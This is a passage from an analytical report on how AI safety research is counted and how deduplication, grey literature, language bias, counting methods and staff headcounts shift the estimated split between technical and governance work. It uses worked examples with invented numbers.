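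If every subfield lacked abstracts equally often, the effect on the ratio would be small. But suppose 90% of technical records and only 50% of governance records have an abstract, and a search finds 80% of relevant papers with an abstract and 40% of those without. The search would then find 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 76%, of the technical papers and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 60%, of the governance papers. This alone would multiply the ratio of technical to governance papers by about 1.3. Leaving out all records without abstracts would raise that factor to 1.8, because the search would then find 72% of the technical papers and 40% of the governance papers.

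### Duplicate versions

Duplicates inflate the count of whichever subfield posts more preprints, which is probably technical research. The same paper may have one record for its arXiv version and another for its conference version, and it counts twice in a database that keeps both.

ETO merges two records into one article if they match on at least two of four features: title, abstract, reference list and DOI. One match is enough if the year or the authors' last names also match. It also merges records from the same year whose combined titles and abstracts are almost identical.

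A preprint that keeps its title and authors is easy to merge under these rules. But if the authors post a paper in 2023 and publish it in 2024 with a new title, a rewritten abstract, extra references and a different DOI, none of the four features match and the years differ, so both records stay. Missing data make such duplicates more likely, because two records can't match on an abstract that neither has.

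Merging also affects dates and venues. ETO gives a merged article its earliest year, so a 2023 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2024 counts towards 2023, while a study based on conference proceedings would count it in 2024. If the sources list several venues, ETO keeps the one that comes last in dictionary order, so a count by venue could put some conference papers under arXiv.

Duplicates probably have little effect on the split if most of them are merged. Suppose 70% of technical papers and 20% of governance papers have both a preprint and a published version, and one pair in ten fails to merge. The count would then include 1.07 records per technical paper and 1.02 per governance paper, which raises the ratio of technical to governance work by only 5%. With no merging, it would include 1.7 and 1.2 records per paper, and the ratio would be 42% too high.

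## Research published outside journals and conferences

Much AI safety research is missing from the usual databases because it appeared as a blog post, forum post or report. Research published outside journals, books and conference proceedings is called grey literature. It also includes preprints, but some large databases already cover those, so posts and reports are the bigger gap.

AI safety researchers rely on work published outside journals and conferences. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), for example, cites blog posts by the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, a short entry on a web forum, and a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum. A count limited to journals and conferences would leave out all of these sources.

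### Where each subfield publishes

Theoretical alignment research often appears on the Alignment Forum, a moderated site for alignment researchers. According to *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the people who answered a 2022 survey called the forum their primary platform for sharing research.

For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the forum, 1,326 blog posts, 323 reports available only as PDFs and 707 arXiv papers. The arXiv papers were only 16% of these four groups combined. Their true share was probably higher, because the team chose arXiv papers conservatively and later found many more. Some forum posts are also newsletters or announcements with no new research.

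The team then sorted the forum posts and arXiv papers into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Most work on theoretical foundations and on governance was on the forum, while applied technical work was mostly on arXiv. The comparison included only these two sources, so it doesn't measure how much governance research appears in law reviews or think-tank reports. The team's summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, also warns that formatting differences between posts and papers bias the clustering.

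Company research pages mostly add technical work, including some on subjects that conferences rarely cover. One is control, which means using an AI system safely even if it may be trying to cause harm. Another is model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the 2026 study of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, nine were on control and five on model organisms. Anthropic and Redwood have published research on these subjects on their own sites.

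Think tanks publish a lot of governance research as reports, but their reports can also be about technical research. Examples include CSET's study of citation clusters and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) survey of technical safety research at AI companies. In the discussion under *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, one commenter noted that the survey had found no papers on control, and another that counting papers sometimes misses valuable research in other forms. Government institutes both test AI models and advise on policy, so anyone counting their reports has to classify each one separately.

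### The Riedel and Deibel database

Riedel and Deibel made an early attempt to count formal and informal work together. In December 2020 they released a database of research on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did). They wanted to help donors assess safety organisations and to provide a base for later reviews of the field.

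They divided the research into technical safety and "meta" safety. Technical safety covers the design and understanding of AI systems, including alignment, robustness and verification (proving that a system has a given property). Meta safety covers governance, policy, forecasting and strategy. Social research has no category of its own. They included only papers motivated by the safety of transformative AI and excluded any that researchers would probably have written without that concern, so most work on present-day fairness would not qualify.

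Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage of only one part of the database, about 360 items that 17 safety organisations had produced since 2016. These were in traditional formats such as journal articles, conference papers, preprints, books and white papers (reports that an institution endorses but no outside reviewer checks). They found them by asking the organisations, almost all of which replied, and by searching publication lists and earlier reviews of the field. The other 570 or so items were older works, blog posts and papers from other organisations, and coverage of these categories was patchy. They included a blog post only if it was already well known in the community.

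### The fall in technical papers in 2020

Riedel and Deibel were surprised to find fewer technical papers in 2020 than in 2019, but no drop in meta safety papers. The size of the technical drop depended on what they counted, and when they included web content, the technical count rose.

| Technical research counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety organisations, traditional formats | 73 | 50 | −32% |
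| All organisations, traditional formats | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Other organisations (the difference) | 19 | 32 | +68% |
| With web content, if 125 and 161 are totals | 125 | 161 | +29% |
| With web content, if 125 and 161 are web items alone | 217 | 243 | +12% |

The last two rows are alternatives because Riedel and Deibel's wording is ambiguous. They write that if they included web content they would have "125 such papers" in 2019 and 161 in 2020. These are more naturally read as totals, which would mean web items rose from 33 to 79. The number of web items rises under either reading, but they caution that a typical blog post is a smaller piece of research than a typical paper. They also call their selection of posts very haphazard, so the rise may partly reflect which posts they happened to include.

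Riedel and Deibel considered several explanations for the fall in formal papers but did not think their data gave strong evidence for any of them. The pandemic might have been a cause, since most of the missing items were conference papers, but meta safety conference papers increased that year. Researchers might also have moved from papers to blog posts, from technical to meta safety, or away from the listed organisations.

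They might also have missed recent papers. An organisation often learns of a new paper only when its author reports it, and a review cannot list papers that appeared after it was written. Riedel and Deibel thought this effect might be large, but it did not explain why only technical research fell. Perhaps organisations knew about their own policy reports immediately and heard about technical conference papers months later, but that would not explain the increase in meta safety conference papers.

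The fall is more surprising given how they dated papers. They dated a preprint by its first appearance, then changed the date when it was formally published. The count for 2020, the latest year, therefore included both new preprints and older ones that had just been published, which should have inflated it. One paper counted towards 2020 had been online since at least 2017.

Later work supports the idea that papers were missing. Kirchner and colleagues started from Riedel and Deibel's database and other existing lists, and also found a recent decline, in their case in arXiv papers. Many of the lists dated from 2020 or earlier, and nobody had updated them. The team trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite, then used it to search arXiv's artificial intelligence category. After they added the new papers, the counts showed a rapid increase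 instead of a decline.

This shows how easily an out-of-date list can produce a false trend, though it doesn't prove that the 2020 fall had the same cause or explain the difference between technical and meta safety. If the number of meta papers had stayed constant, the fall from 73 to 50 technical papers would have cut the ratio of technical to meta research by about a third in one year, even if the missing papers existed but weren't listed.

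### Steinhardt's objection

In the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected that the list favoured large organisations such as DeepMind. He compared two papers from the same year with the same first author, Dan Hendrycks. The database included the one on a method called AugMix but not the one on common corruptions of images, which had four times as many citations. Steinhardt argued that the main difference was the AugMix paper's co-authors at DeepMind. He thought this bias was especially unfair to junior PhD students.

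Riedel replied that the list favoured safety organisations rather than large ones, and perhaps small safety organisations most of all, because they tended to answer emails. He agreed that leaving out unaffiliated researchers was unfair, but had no easy way to track them. Steinhardt suggested following citations and checking researchers' personal pages. Riedel said he and Deibel had tried following citations and looking for papers beyond the organisations' lists, but found too few new papers to justify the hours it took.

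They also disagreed about which papers to include. Riedel considered Hendrycks's papers borderline because they would probably have been written even if nobody had worried about transformative AI. Steinhardt replied that this standard would also exclude about half of DeepMind's papers, since they covered almost the same topics as university papers that Riedel expected to drop. Riedel said he would drop most of them. Steinhardt also worried that people judge motivation by an organisation's reputation. He argued that if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published little-noticed work on verification, that work would have qualified, while the university papers that made verification a productive area might not.

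Steinhardt's objection is convincing for technical research, since many university researchers work on robustness and verification. Collecting papers through safety organisations would miss much of their output and make technical research look smaller. The same method also misses papers by law professors on AI liability, so its net effect on the split is unclear. Adding the most cited missing papers would not resolve this uncertainty, because Steinhardt's examples were all technical.

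### Scraping company research pages

Software can collect publications directly from company websites, without waiting for organisations to send lists. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The 145 blog posts, 38% of the total, are the main addition to what a database search would find, since many of DeepMind's papers probably already have database records.

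Finke gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. He counted an item as safety research if its safety probability rounded to one, then fitted a curve to show how the safety share of each company's output had changed. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did.

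The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who suggested that the company's product side might have begun publishing more. A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *How much of AI labs research is safety*, offered another explanation, that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke's software had not searched. The commenter had Claude list examples, and its answer included 14 research posts, a set of programme announcements and a note that there were many others. Finke agreed that he would need to produce a second version.

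Those 14 posts could change the result considerably. If 34 of the original 86 posts were about safety (an invented number), the share would be 40%. Adding the 14 would raise it to 48%. At least some of the posts on the alignment site date from 2025, so leaving them out could also have exaggerated the decline. Omitting one web address can affect a count as much as using the wrong search term in a database.

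Even a complete scrape would not show how a company divides its research. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies publish little of their work on making language models more capable, while DeepMind publishes a lot of research on using AI in science. So the share of a company's published items that are about safety can change with its publication policy, even if its research stays the same. Finke's three categories also don't separate technical from governance research.

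### Counts that include forum posts

*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* covers a wider range of sources. For the year to 30 November 2025, its team considered all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong posts on AI, arXiv papers that matched a few search terms, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers, along with conference pages and other people's lists. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the team collected 3,300 candidate links and kept about 800, though elsewhere the page gives these figures as more than 2,000 and about 700. A language model helped filter the links but systematically left out some kinds of work, so the team went through the filtered links by hand.

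The 800 links are up from about 300 in the 2024 review and 200 in 2023. The team says that the field grew and that they searched harder, and their estimate that the field grows about 20% a year suggests that the searching mattered more. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so wider searching or other changes in the review would account for the other 440. Treating the number of links as a measure of output would imply that the field grew by 167% in a year.

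The review excludes policy and strategy, so it gives no split between technical and governance research. Nobody appears to have published a similar count of reports from think tanks and government institutes. Adding forum posts to a database count just because they are easy to collect is therefore risky, since the technical total would include much of its grey literature while the governance total would still lack most of its reports.

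### One item, very different amounts of work

Most counts give a short blog post, a conference paper and a 200-page report equal weight. Finke considers this the biggest fault of his analysis. He thinks OpenAI sets a higher standard for blog posts than Anthropic does, and that adding a paper to DeepMind's index means something different from putting a post on a company's front page. Formal papers also vary. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, compiled by a newcomer to the field, describes most of the nearly 4,000 papers in its database as not substantive.

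The count also depends on how authors package their work. Joe Carlsmith's "Can we safely automate alignment research?" is one essay in a series. Each essay counts separately, but the series would have counted once if he had published it as a single report. Cross-posting can also inflate the total. Riedel and Deibel's announcement appeared on both the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, and Kirchner's team realised halfway through collecting posts from some personal blogs that the posts were already on a forum.

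One answer is to weight each format. In an invented example, technical researchers produce 600 papers, 900 posts and 20 reports, while governance researchers produce 60 papers, 60 posts and 120 reports. The weights in the table are also invented.

| What counts, and for how much | Technical | Governance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers only | 600 | 60 | 10 to 1 |
| Papers and posts, one each | 1,500 | 120 | 12.5 to 1 |
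| Papers, posts and reports, one each | 1,520 | 240 | 6.3 to 1 |
| As above, but a post counts as 0.2 | 800 | 192 | 4.2 to 1 |
| As above, and a report counts as 3 | 840 | 432 | 1.9 to 1 |

Adding posts but not reports makes technical research look even more dominant. Adding both lowers the ratio to 6.3 to 1, and weighting the publications can then lower it to less than 2 to 1. A report with ten authors and a year's work behind it may deserve a weight of 3 or more, but a 200-page report that mostly summarises earlier research may not.

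Finke suggests weighting each item by its number of authors or some other estimate of effort. Riedel and Deibel instead left web content out of their main analysis. For AI Impacts, an organisation that publishes much of its work on a blog and a wiki, they included only featured articles. This avoids counting every wiki page as a paper, but it also excludes real research. Reporting papers, posts and reports separately for each subfield would include all the work and let readers apply their own weights.

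## How language bias affects the split

Most of the estimates so far depend on English text, whether in the search query, the classifier or the papers themselves. An article in Chinese about liability for AI could be missing from such a count for any of three reasons:

1. The database does not index it.
2. The database indexes it, but the record has missing or wrong language data, so a language filter removes it.
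3. The record is accurate, but the English query or classifier cannot read it.

All three lower the count of governance papers and affect ETO's figures, but they need different remedies.

### Articles that the database does not index

English dominates the selective databases. Visser and colleagues found that 96% of the documents in their version of Web of Science were in English, compared with 90% in Scopus and 86% in Dimensions. The non-English documents in each database are mostly different. Only 21% of those in Scopus had a match in Web of Science, and only 19% of those in Dimensions had a match in Scopus. Two people who search different databases could therefore each miss most non-English research, but different parts of it.

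Chinese-language research is probably the largest gap. ETO describes Chinese as the most common language in academic publishing after English. Much of this research is in the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a Chinese database of journals, dissertations, conference papers and other material. For *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020), Ish, Lohn and Curriden searched Scopus for "machine learning" and found 4,365 articles by authors at Chinese institutions. They got 10,733 results when they searched CNKI for the equivalent Chinese term. They took this as a sign that the two literatures were roughly equal in size, although the second number is about 2.5 times the first. The comparison is crude, since the CNKI results may include dissertations and some papers have a version in each language. Ish and colleagues also warn that research published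 in Chinese may cover a different mix of topics, which matters more for the split than the total number of papers does.

CSET's merged corpus used to include CNKI. In 2022, CSET's *Counting AI Research* compared trends in AI research in the corpus with and without CNKI. CSET also made this comparison for authors at China's Ministry of Public Security, which is in charge of the police. Between 2010 and 2020, they published more AI research in CNKI than in the rest of the corpus, which is mostly in English, so an English-only count would have missed over half of their work. One ministry is weak evidence about Chinese research in general, but such a count clearly misses a large share of the research by some groups of authors.

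None of the five suppliers of ETO's current corpus is a Chinese-language database. ETO says Chinese policies have made data on Chinese-language publications difficult to obtain, so the corpus contains relatively few of them. It therefore limits its safety figures to articles with English text, and it warns users to be especially careful with figures about China.

People who get the data second-hand may not know about this limit. *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), an Our World in Data chart based on CSET data, described its coverage as English- and Chinese-language publications. Six months later, the notes to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) described the coverage as only articles with English titles or abstracts, and added that many Chinese journals were missing from the sources. These descriptions don't show whether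 the data had changed or only the wording.

### Records with missing or wrong language data

OpenAlex covers more languages than Web of Science, but its language labels are often wrong. For *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024) sampled 6,836 articles from 2000 to 2020. Fourteen people looked up the full texts and determined the language of 5,747. OpenAlex labels 75% of its articles as English, but the team estimated the true share at 68% after correcting for the labeling errors found in the sample.

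The labels for Chinese were the least accurate. About 64% of the articles labelled Chinese were in Chinese, and an estimated 5.5 million articles in Chinese were labelled English. The team estimates that OpenAlex holds nearly twice as many Chinese articles as its labels indicate, and nearly three times as many Russian ones.

These errors probably arise because OpenAlex detects the language from the abstract, or from the title if there is no abstract. Most non-English papers also have a title and abstract in English. Such errors can help a count of AI safety research. OpenAlex labels a Chinese article with an English abstract as English, so the article passes an English-only filter and an English query can find it.

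A filter that keeps only English records would drop English papers that are mislabelled as another language. About a quarter of the articles labelled French or German were in another language, and Céspedes and colleagues found more English papers labelled French or German than French or German papers labelled English. It is unclear whether governance papers are mislabelled this way more often, because the team found so many errors in OpenAlex's subject labels that it decided not to compare disciplines.

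ETO identifies the language of each article itself instead of relying on OpenAlex's labels. According to the documentation for its overlay, a dataset that adds ETO's own labels to OpenAlex, ETO detects the language of the title and abstract separately and records it only if the software marks the result as reliable. The language of the full text makes no difference. An article with no abstract and a very short title could be excluded because the software has little text to analyze.

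### Text that the query or classifier cannot read

In ETO's overlay, the label for whether a work is about AI can be true, false or blank, with blank meaning that ETO never ran the classifier because the title and abstract were missing or not in English. The AI safety label is also blank for every work that wasn't identified as AI research. Treating a blank as a "no" would therefore count an unclassified Chinese article on AI safety as being about something else. Counting the blank AI labels by title language would show how many works in each language were never classified, though it would leave out works missing from OpenAlex.

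CSET recommended applying its AI classifier to English text and a keyword search to Chinese text. In its Country Activity Tracker, a tool for comparing countries, CSET supplemented the classifier with a list of English and Chinese phrases. Keywords recover papers that the classifier can't process, but the English and Chinese parts of the count then have different precision and recall. For example, a list with many Chinese terms for machine learning and few for regulation would recover a larger share of the technical research than of the governance research.

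### When missing papers change the split

Like any other gap in coverage or recall, language bias changes the split only if the two subfields lose different shares of their papers:

ratio counted = true ratio × (1 − technical share lost) / (1 − governance share lost)

The table applies this to a true ratio of 4 technical papers for each governance paper.

| Technical papers lost | Governance papers lost | Ratio counted |
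|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 4 to 1 |
| 30% | 30% | 4 to 1 |
| 10% | 20% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 40% | 6 to 1 |
| 30% | 10% | 3.1 to 1 |

Language bias distorts a ranking of countries more easily than it distorts the split between types of work. If Chinese researchers publish half of their papers only in Chinese and American researchers publish all of theirs in English, an English-only count halves China's output relative to that of the United States. This happens even if technical and governance researchers within each country publish in English at the same rate.

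Counting only English publications can change the split if some fields publish in the national language more often than others, for instance if lawyers do so more often than computer scientists. It can also change the split when all fields in a country publish in English at the same rate, if some countries concentrate on one subfield. Suppose an English-speaking country produces 900 technical and 300 governance papers, all in English, and another country produces 600 and 100, half of each in its own language. The true ratio is 1,500 to 400, or 3.75 to 1. An English-only count gives 1,200 to 350, or about 3.4 to 1, which understates technical research because the second country does proportionally more technical work and half of its papers are left out.

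Similar arithmetic suggests that ETO's 2% figure for safety research is fairly robust to missing Chinese-language articles. ETO's *The state of global AI research* counts about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, 25% of them with Chinese authors. Suppose Chinese researchers published as many again, another 300,000, only in Chinese. Safety's share of AI research would be 1.6% if none of these were about safety, and 2.4% if 4% were. The lower end is more likely if Chinese researchers have similar interests in both languages, since ETO found that they did relatively less safety research than Americans.

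### Whether governance papers are less often in English

A search limited to English probably misses more governance papers than technical ones. A law article often concerns one country's courts and statutes, so most of its readers are in that country. Machine learning researchers usually write for an international audience and submit their work to English-language conferences.

The available evidence covers whole disciplines, not AI specifically. *Non-English language publications in Citation Indexes* (Moskaleva and Akoev, 2019) compares the indexes that make up Web of Science. Among conference papers, the non-English share was seven times as high in the social sciences and humanities as in science and engineering. In the arts and humanities journal index, more than 25% of documents were not in English.

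A sevenfold difference in the share of papers not in English can have a small or large effect on the split, depending on the shares themselves. If 1% of technical papers and 7% of governance papers are not in English, and the count misses all of them, the ratio of technical to governance papers rises by only 6%. If the shares are 5% and 35%, it rises by 46%.

The indexes also contain only work selected for Web of Science, so non-English work probably makes up a larger share of all published research. Moskaleva and Akoev cite a 2018 study of European publications in the social sciences and humanities, which found that Web of Science covered 50.4% of Denmark's output and 15% of Poland's. Language can't explain all of the missing work, because Web of Science covers relatively few books.

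Web of Science may also exclude non-English journals more strictly in the social sciences. Mongeon and Paul-Hus compared the languages of its journals with those in Ulrich's directory. English was overrepresented in every broad field. Nine languages had a larger share of Web of Science than of the directory in the natural sciences and engineering, but most languages had a smaller share in the other fields. A count based on Web of Science could therefore miss more governance papers than technical papers, even if both were published equally often in languages other than English.

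### AI ethics in CNKI and Web of Science

In a University of Helsinki master's thesis, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, Jiang (2025) used a language model to compare the topics of 1,442 articles on AI ethics from 2015 to 2024. Jiang took 844 articles from CNKI, all in Chinese and by authors at Chinese institutions, and 598 from Web of Science, all in English and by authors at institutions in the European Union. Jiang classed each article as social science or science by the citation index its journal belonged to.

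| Source | Social science | Science | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNKI, articles retrieved | 2,181 | 158 | 13.8 to 1 |
| CNKI, articles analysed | 705 | 139 | 5.1 to 1 |
| Web of Science, articles retrieved | 435 | 444 | 1 to 1 |
| Web of Science, articles analysed | 271 | 327 | 0.8 to 1 |

The articles Jiang analysed are a poor basis for estimating a split. Because there were far more Chinese articles, Jiang cut most of the social science groups to the 30% that CNKI ranked as most relevant, but did not cut the science articles this way. This is the main reason the Chinese ratio fell from 13.8 to 5.1.

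In the Web of Science results, articles on AI ethics are evenly divided between social science and science journals. Adding results from CNKI, a Chinese database, gives 2,616 articles in social science journals and 602 in science journals, a ratio of 4.3 to 1. Including a Chinese database could therefore greatly change how social the field appears.

But Jiang's comparison doesn't show that language causes the difference, because the two groups also differ in country and database. Chinese computer scientists who write about AI ethics in English appear in neither group, nor do European lawyers who write in German or French. The queries also differ. The Chinese query combined the term for artificial intelligence with either of two words for ethics or morality and used CNKI's own subject fields. The English query looked for "artificial", "intelligence" and "ethics" in titles, abstracts and keywords.

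Counting English-language articles by Chinese authors in Web of Science would help to separate these explanations. If the articles were split evenly between social science and science, language or the database would be a more likely cause of the difference than the country. If social science led by 14 to 1, the country would be the more likely cause. Either way, the figures show where articles on ethics appear, and a search for "ethics" would miss most technical safety research.

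Jiang's study also gives some evidence about whether language models can read Chinese papers. Jiang compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with hand annotations of 78 articles and calculated an F1 score for each of 29 topics in four groups of articles per region. The score exceeded 0.65 in 74.1% of the 116 European cases and 71.6% of the 116 Chinese ones. Jiang concluded that the model was more accurate in English, but the gap is only three cases. A language model could probably read Chinese records well enough for a count, if the researcher could obtain them.

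### The English-language limit in "Whose fairness?"

In *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) analysed 692 papers on bias in AI. They searched Scopus and four other databases with English terms, then added papers from FAccT and papers found by following citations. The first author was in the United States for 337 papers (48.7%) and in China for 51.

Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are mostly in English and favour wealthier countries, so they can't fully separate a lack of research elsewhere from a lack of coverage. They argue that broader coverage might change the size of the imbalance but is unlikely to reverse it.

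Including Chinese-language papers could plausibly close the gap between China and the United States, but this is untested. China would need another 286 first-authored papers to match the United States, more than five times the number it has in the collection. Jiang's search found 2,339 AI ethics articles in the Chinese database CNKI, and if one in eight were about bias, that would close the gap. However, the 692 papers are probably only a fraction of the English-language research on bias, so a fairer comparison would also need a fuller search for American papers.

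The argument also concerns countries, and adding missing Chinese papers could shift the split between subjects in either direction. Chinese authors contributed 19.1% of the research on language models in the collection but only 1.5% of the research on general fairness. If these are shares of the 151 language model papers and 319 general fairness papers, they correspond to about 29 and 5 papers. Doubling both counts would lower the ratio of general fairness to language model papers from 2.1 to 1.8. If the 34 extra papers were all about general fairness, the ratio would instead rise to 2.3. Correcting the split therefore requires some idea of the missing papers' subjects as well as a good estimate of their number.

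### An example with assumed shares

The next example uses invented numbers to follow papers through all three kinds of loss. It starts with 1,000 technical papers, 10% of them not in English, and 250 governance papers, 40% of them not in English, so each subfield has 100 non-English papers.

Suppose the database holds every paper written in English and, for simplicity, that an English query finds them all. The database holds only 60 of the 100 non-English technical papers and 40 of the 100 non-English governance papers. Of these, 48 technical and 24 governance records have an English title or abstract that the software correctly identifies as English. The query finds 36 of the 48 technical records and 12 of the 24 governance records, because some translated titles and abstracts use unusual terms.

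| Papers remaining | Technical | Governance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers that exist | 1,000 | 250 | 4 to 1 |
| In the database | 960 | 190 | 5.1 to 1 |
| With text identified as English | 948 | 174 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Found by the query | 936 | 162 | 5.8 to 1 |

The count overstates the ratio by 44%, and most of the error comes from papers that the database doesn't hold. A model that could read every language would find all the papers in the database but would lower the ratio only to 5.1 to 1. To get closer to the true ratio, the researcher would have to add sources such as CNKI, and might then count a paper twice if it has separate Chinese and English versions.

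The result depends mostly on the assumed shares of non-English papers. If 30% of technical papers were in languages other than English instead of 10%, and the count missed the same fraction of them as before, it would include 808 technical papers and the ratio would be 5 to 1. Researchers could replace these assumptions with estimates by collecting the full publication lists of technical and governance researchers in several countries and recording the language of each paper. These lists, like those for testing recall, would need to come from outside the database, for example from the researchers or their universities.

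## Turning paper counts into estimates of effort

Even a count that found every paper in every language would still measure output. To estimate effort, a researcher also needs to know how much work goes into a typical paper and how much work never reaches the public:

person-years of effort = papers × authors per paper × years per author per paper / share of effort that leads to public papers

Suppose technical and governance research each produce 100 papers a year. Each technical paper has six authors who each spend four months on it, and each governance paper has two authors who each spend six months. The technical papers then take 200 person-years and the governance papers 100, so technical research takes twice as much effort even though the paper counts are equal. All numbers in this example are invented.

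Private work can change the ratio again. If half of all technical effort stays inside companies and all governance effort leads to public papers, the true ratio of technical to governance effort is 4 to 1. If all technical effort leads to public papers and half of governance effort goes into confidential advice to governments, the ratio is 1 to 1.

The ratio also depends on whether effort is measured in time or money, because technical experiments often need a lot of computing power. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year and each technical paper needs another $100,000 of computing, the technical papers cost $50 million and the governance papers $20 million. The ratio is therefore 2.5 to 1 in money, compared with 2 to 1 in person-years.

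When a field is growing, unequal publication delays skew paper counts toward the subfield that publishes faster. Suppose technical and governance research both grow by 30% a year, but technical papers appear six months after the work and governance papers two years after. This year's governance papers then come from a much smaller workforce than the current one, and the ratio of technical to governance papers will be about 1.5 times as high as it would be with equal delays.

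### Full and fractional counting

Some researchers try to account for team size in their counts. If a paper has two authors at a university and one at a company, full counting gives each author one credit, for three credits in total. If the count is by institution, the university and the company get one credit each. Fractional counting gives each author a third of a credit, so the university gets two-thirds and the company one-third.

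Fractional counting is usually fairer for comparing institutions, because full counting favours those whose staff join large collaborations. But it doesn't help compare effort between subfields, because every paper's fractions add up to one, so a subfield's total is just its number of papers. In the example above, fractional counting gives 100 technical and 100 governance papers. Full counting by author gives 600 and 200 credits, or 3 to 1, because the technical papers have more authors. That is closer to the 2 to 1 ratio of person-years, but it is too high because an author who spends four months on a paper gets the same credit as one who spends six.

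### Safety research at companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used fractional counting to compare five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The team collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and, with the help of a language model, identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. Most records came from OpenAlex, which had no Anthropic papers, so the team added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

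Despite the title, most of the 1,178 papers are not governance research in the sense used here. Strauss and colleagues define AI governance research as all technical and applied work on safety and reliability, before and after a system's release. They sorted the papers into eight categories:

- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- post-deployment risks and model traits
- ethics and bias
- multi-agent and agentic safety
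- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

The table shows how much the counting method matters.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, unadjusted | 795 | 383 |
| All generative AI papers, unadjusted | 6,899 | 2,540 |
| Safety share, unadjusted | 12% | 15% |
| Safety papers, fractional | 438 | 255 |
| All generative AI papers, fractional | 3,578 | 1,527 |
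| Safety share, fractional | 12% | 17% |

It is easy to get these shares wrong. In their table of fractional counts, Strauss and colleagues list 438 and 255 safety papers beside 3,140 and 1,272 papers labelled "All Generative AI", which would make the shares 14% and 20%. But the larger figures seem to leave out the safety papers. Adding them back gives 3,578 and 1,527, exactly the totals in another of their tables. (They give the shares as 12% and 16%.)

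Fractional counting lowers the ratio of university to company safety papers from 2.1 to 1.7, but hardly changes the share of each group's research that is about safety. One of its rules slightly favours the eleven institutions. If an author lists several affiliations, all of that author's credit goes to one of the eleven where possible.

Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. The companies consistently gave low priority to policy and governance, post-deployment risks and model traits. Ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities. The categories may partly explain the low figure for governance, because each paper could have only one, and the definition of testing and evaluation includes auditing, which is often a governance subject. The OpenAlex search also required a term such as "language model" or "GPT", so it would miss an article on regulating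 AI in general.

A low count of policy papers doesn't show how many people at these companies work on policy, since much of that work may go into internal rules or talks with governments. Technical research can stay private too. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons, and suggest that its shift from pure research to products also played a part. Either change could reduce the number of papers without its researchers working less.

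The companies produced 30% of the generative AI papers on fractional counts but received 60% of the citations. Citations measure influence rather than effort, and a few papers can dominate the total. Strauss and colleagues note that one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations seems to be missing from their data. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

### Counting people

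Counting people instead of papers avoids having to estimate the effort behind each paper. The most detailed public headcount, from 2025, estimates that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, in full-time equivalents (two half-time staff count as one). The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. If the two sets of estimates are comparable, the ratio of technical to non-technical staff fell from 3:1 to about 1.2:1 in three years.

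Publication counts give far higher ratios. Silva and Oduro's conference data imply about 11 technical papers for each governance paper, and the study of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS implies nearly 90. Much of the difference comes from who counts as non-technical staff. One version of the headcount gives each organisation a category, and adding up the entries shows what they do:

| Category of non-technical organisation | Staff |
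|---|---|
| Governance | 223 |
| Research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Forecasting | 20 |
| Whistleblower support and watchdogs | 6 |
| Total | 489 |

The governance category includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which is a regulator, and the advocacy category includes 20 at the campaign group PauseAI. Few of them are likely to write research papers. The same version lists 620 technical staff at active organisations. The ratio of technical to non-technical staff is 1.3 to 1 counting all non-technical staff, and 3.9 to 1 counting only those at organisations labelled as research. The second figure is probably too high, because the governance category also includes research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has 40 staff.

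The numbers for individual organisations are rough. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on the list. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of very advanced AI. The list also included Apart Research twice.

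A more serious problem is that the list covers organisations known for AI safety, so, like Riedel and Deibel's database, it probably misses many university researchers in both subfields. The effect on the ratio is unclear.

The growth rates are even less reliable. The author estimated that technical staff grew by 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%, but assumed that every organisation had always been its current size. The rates therefore reflect when organisations started more than how they grew. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

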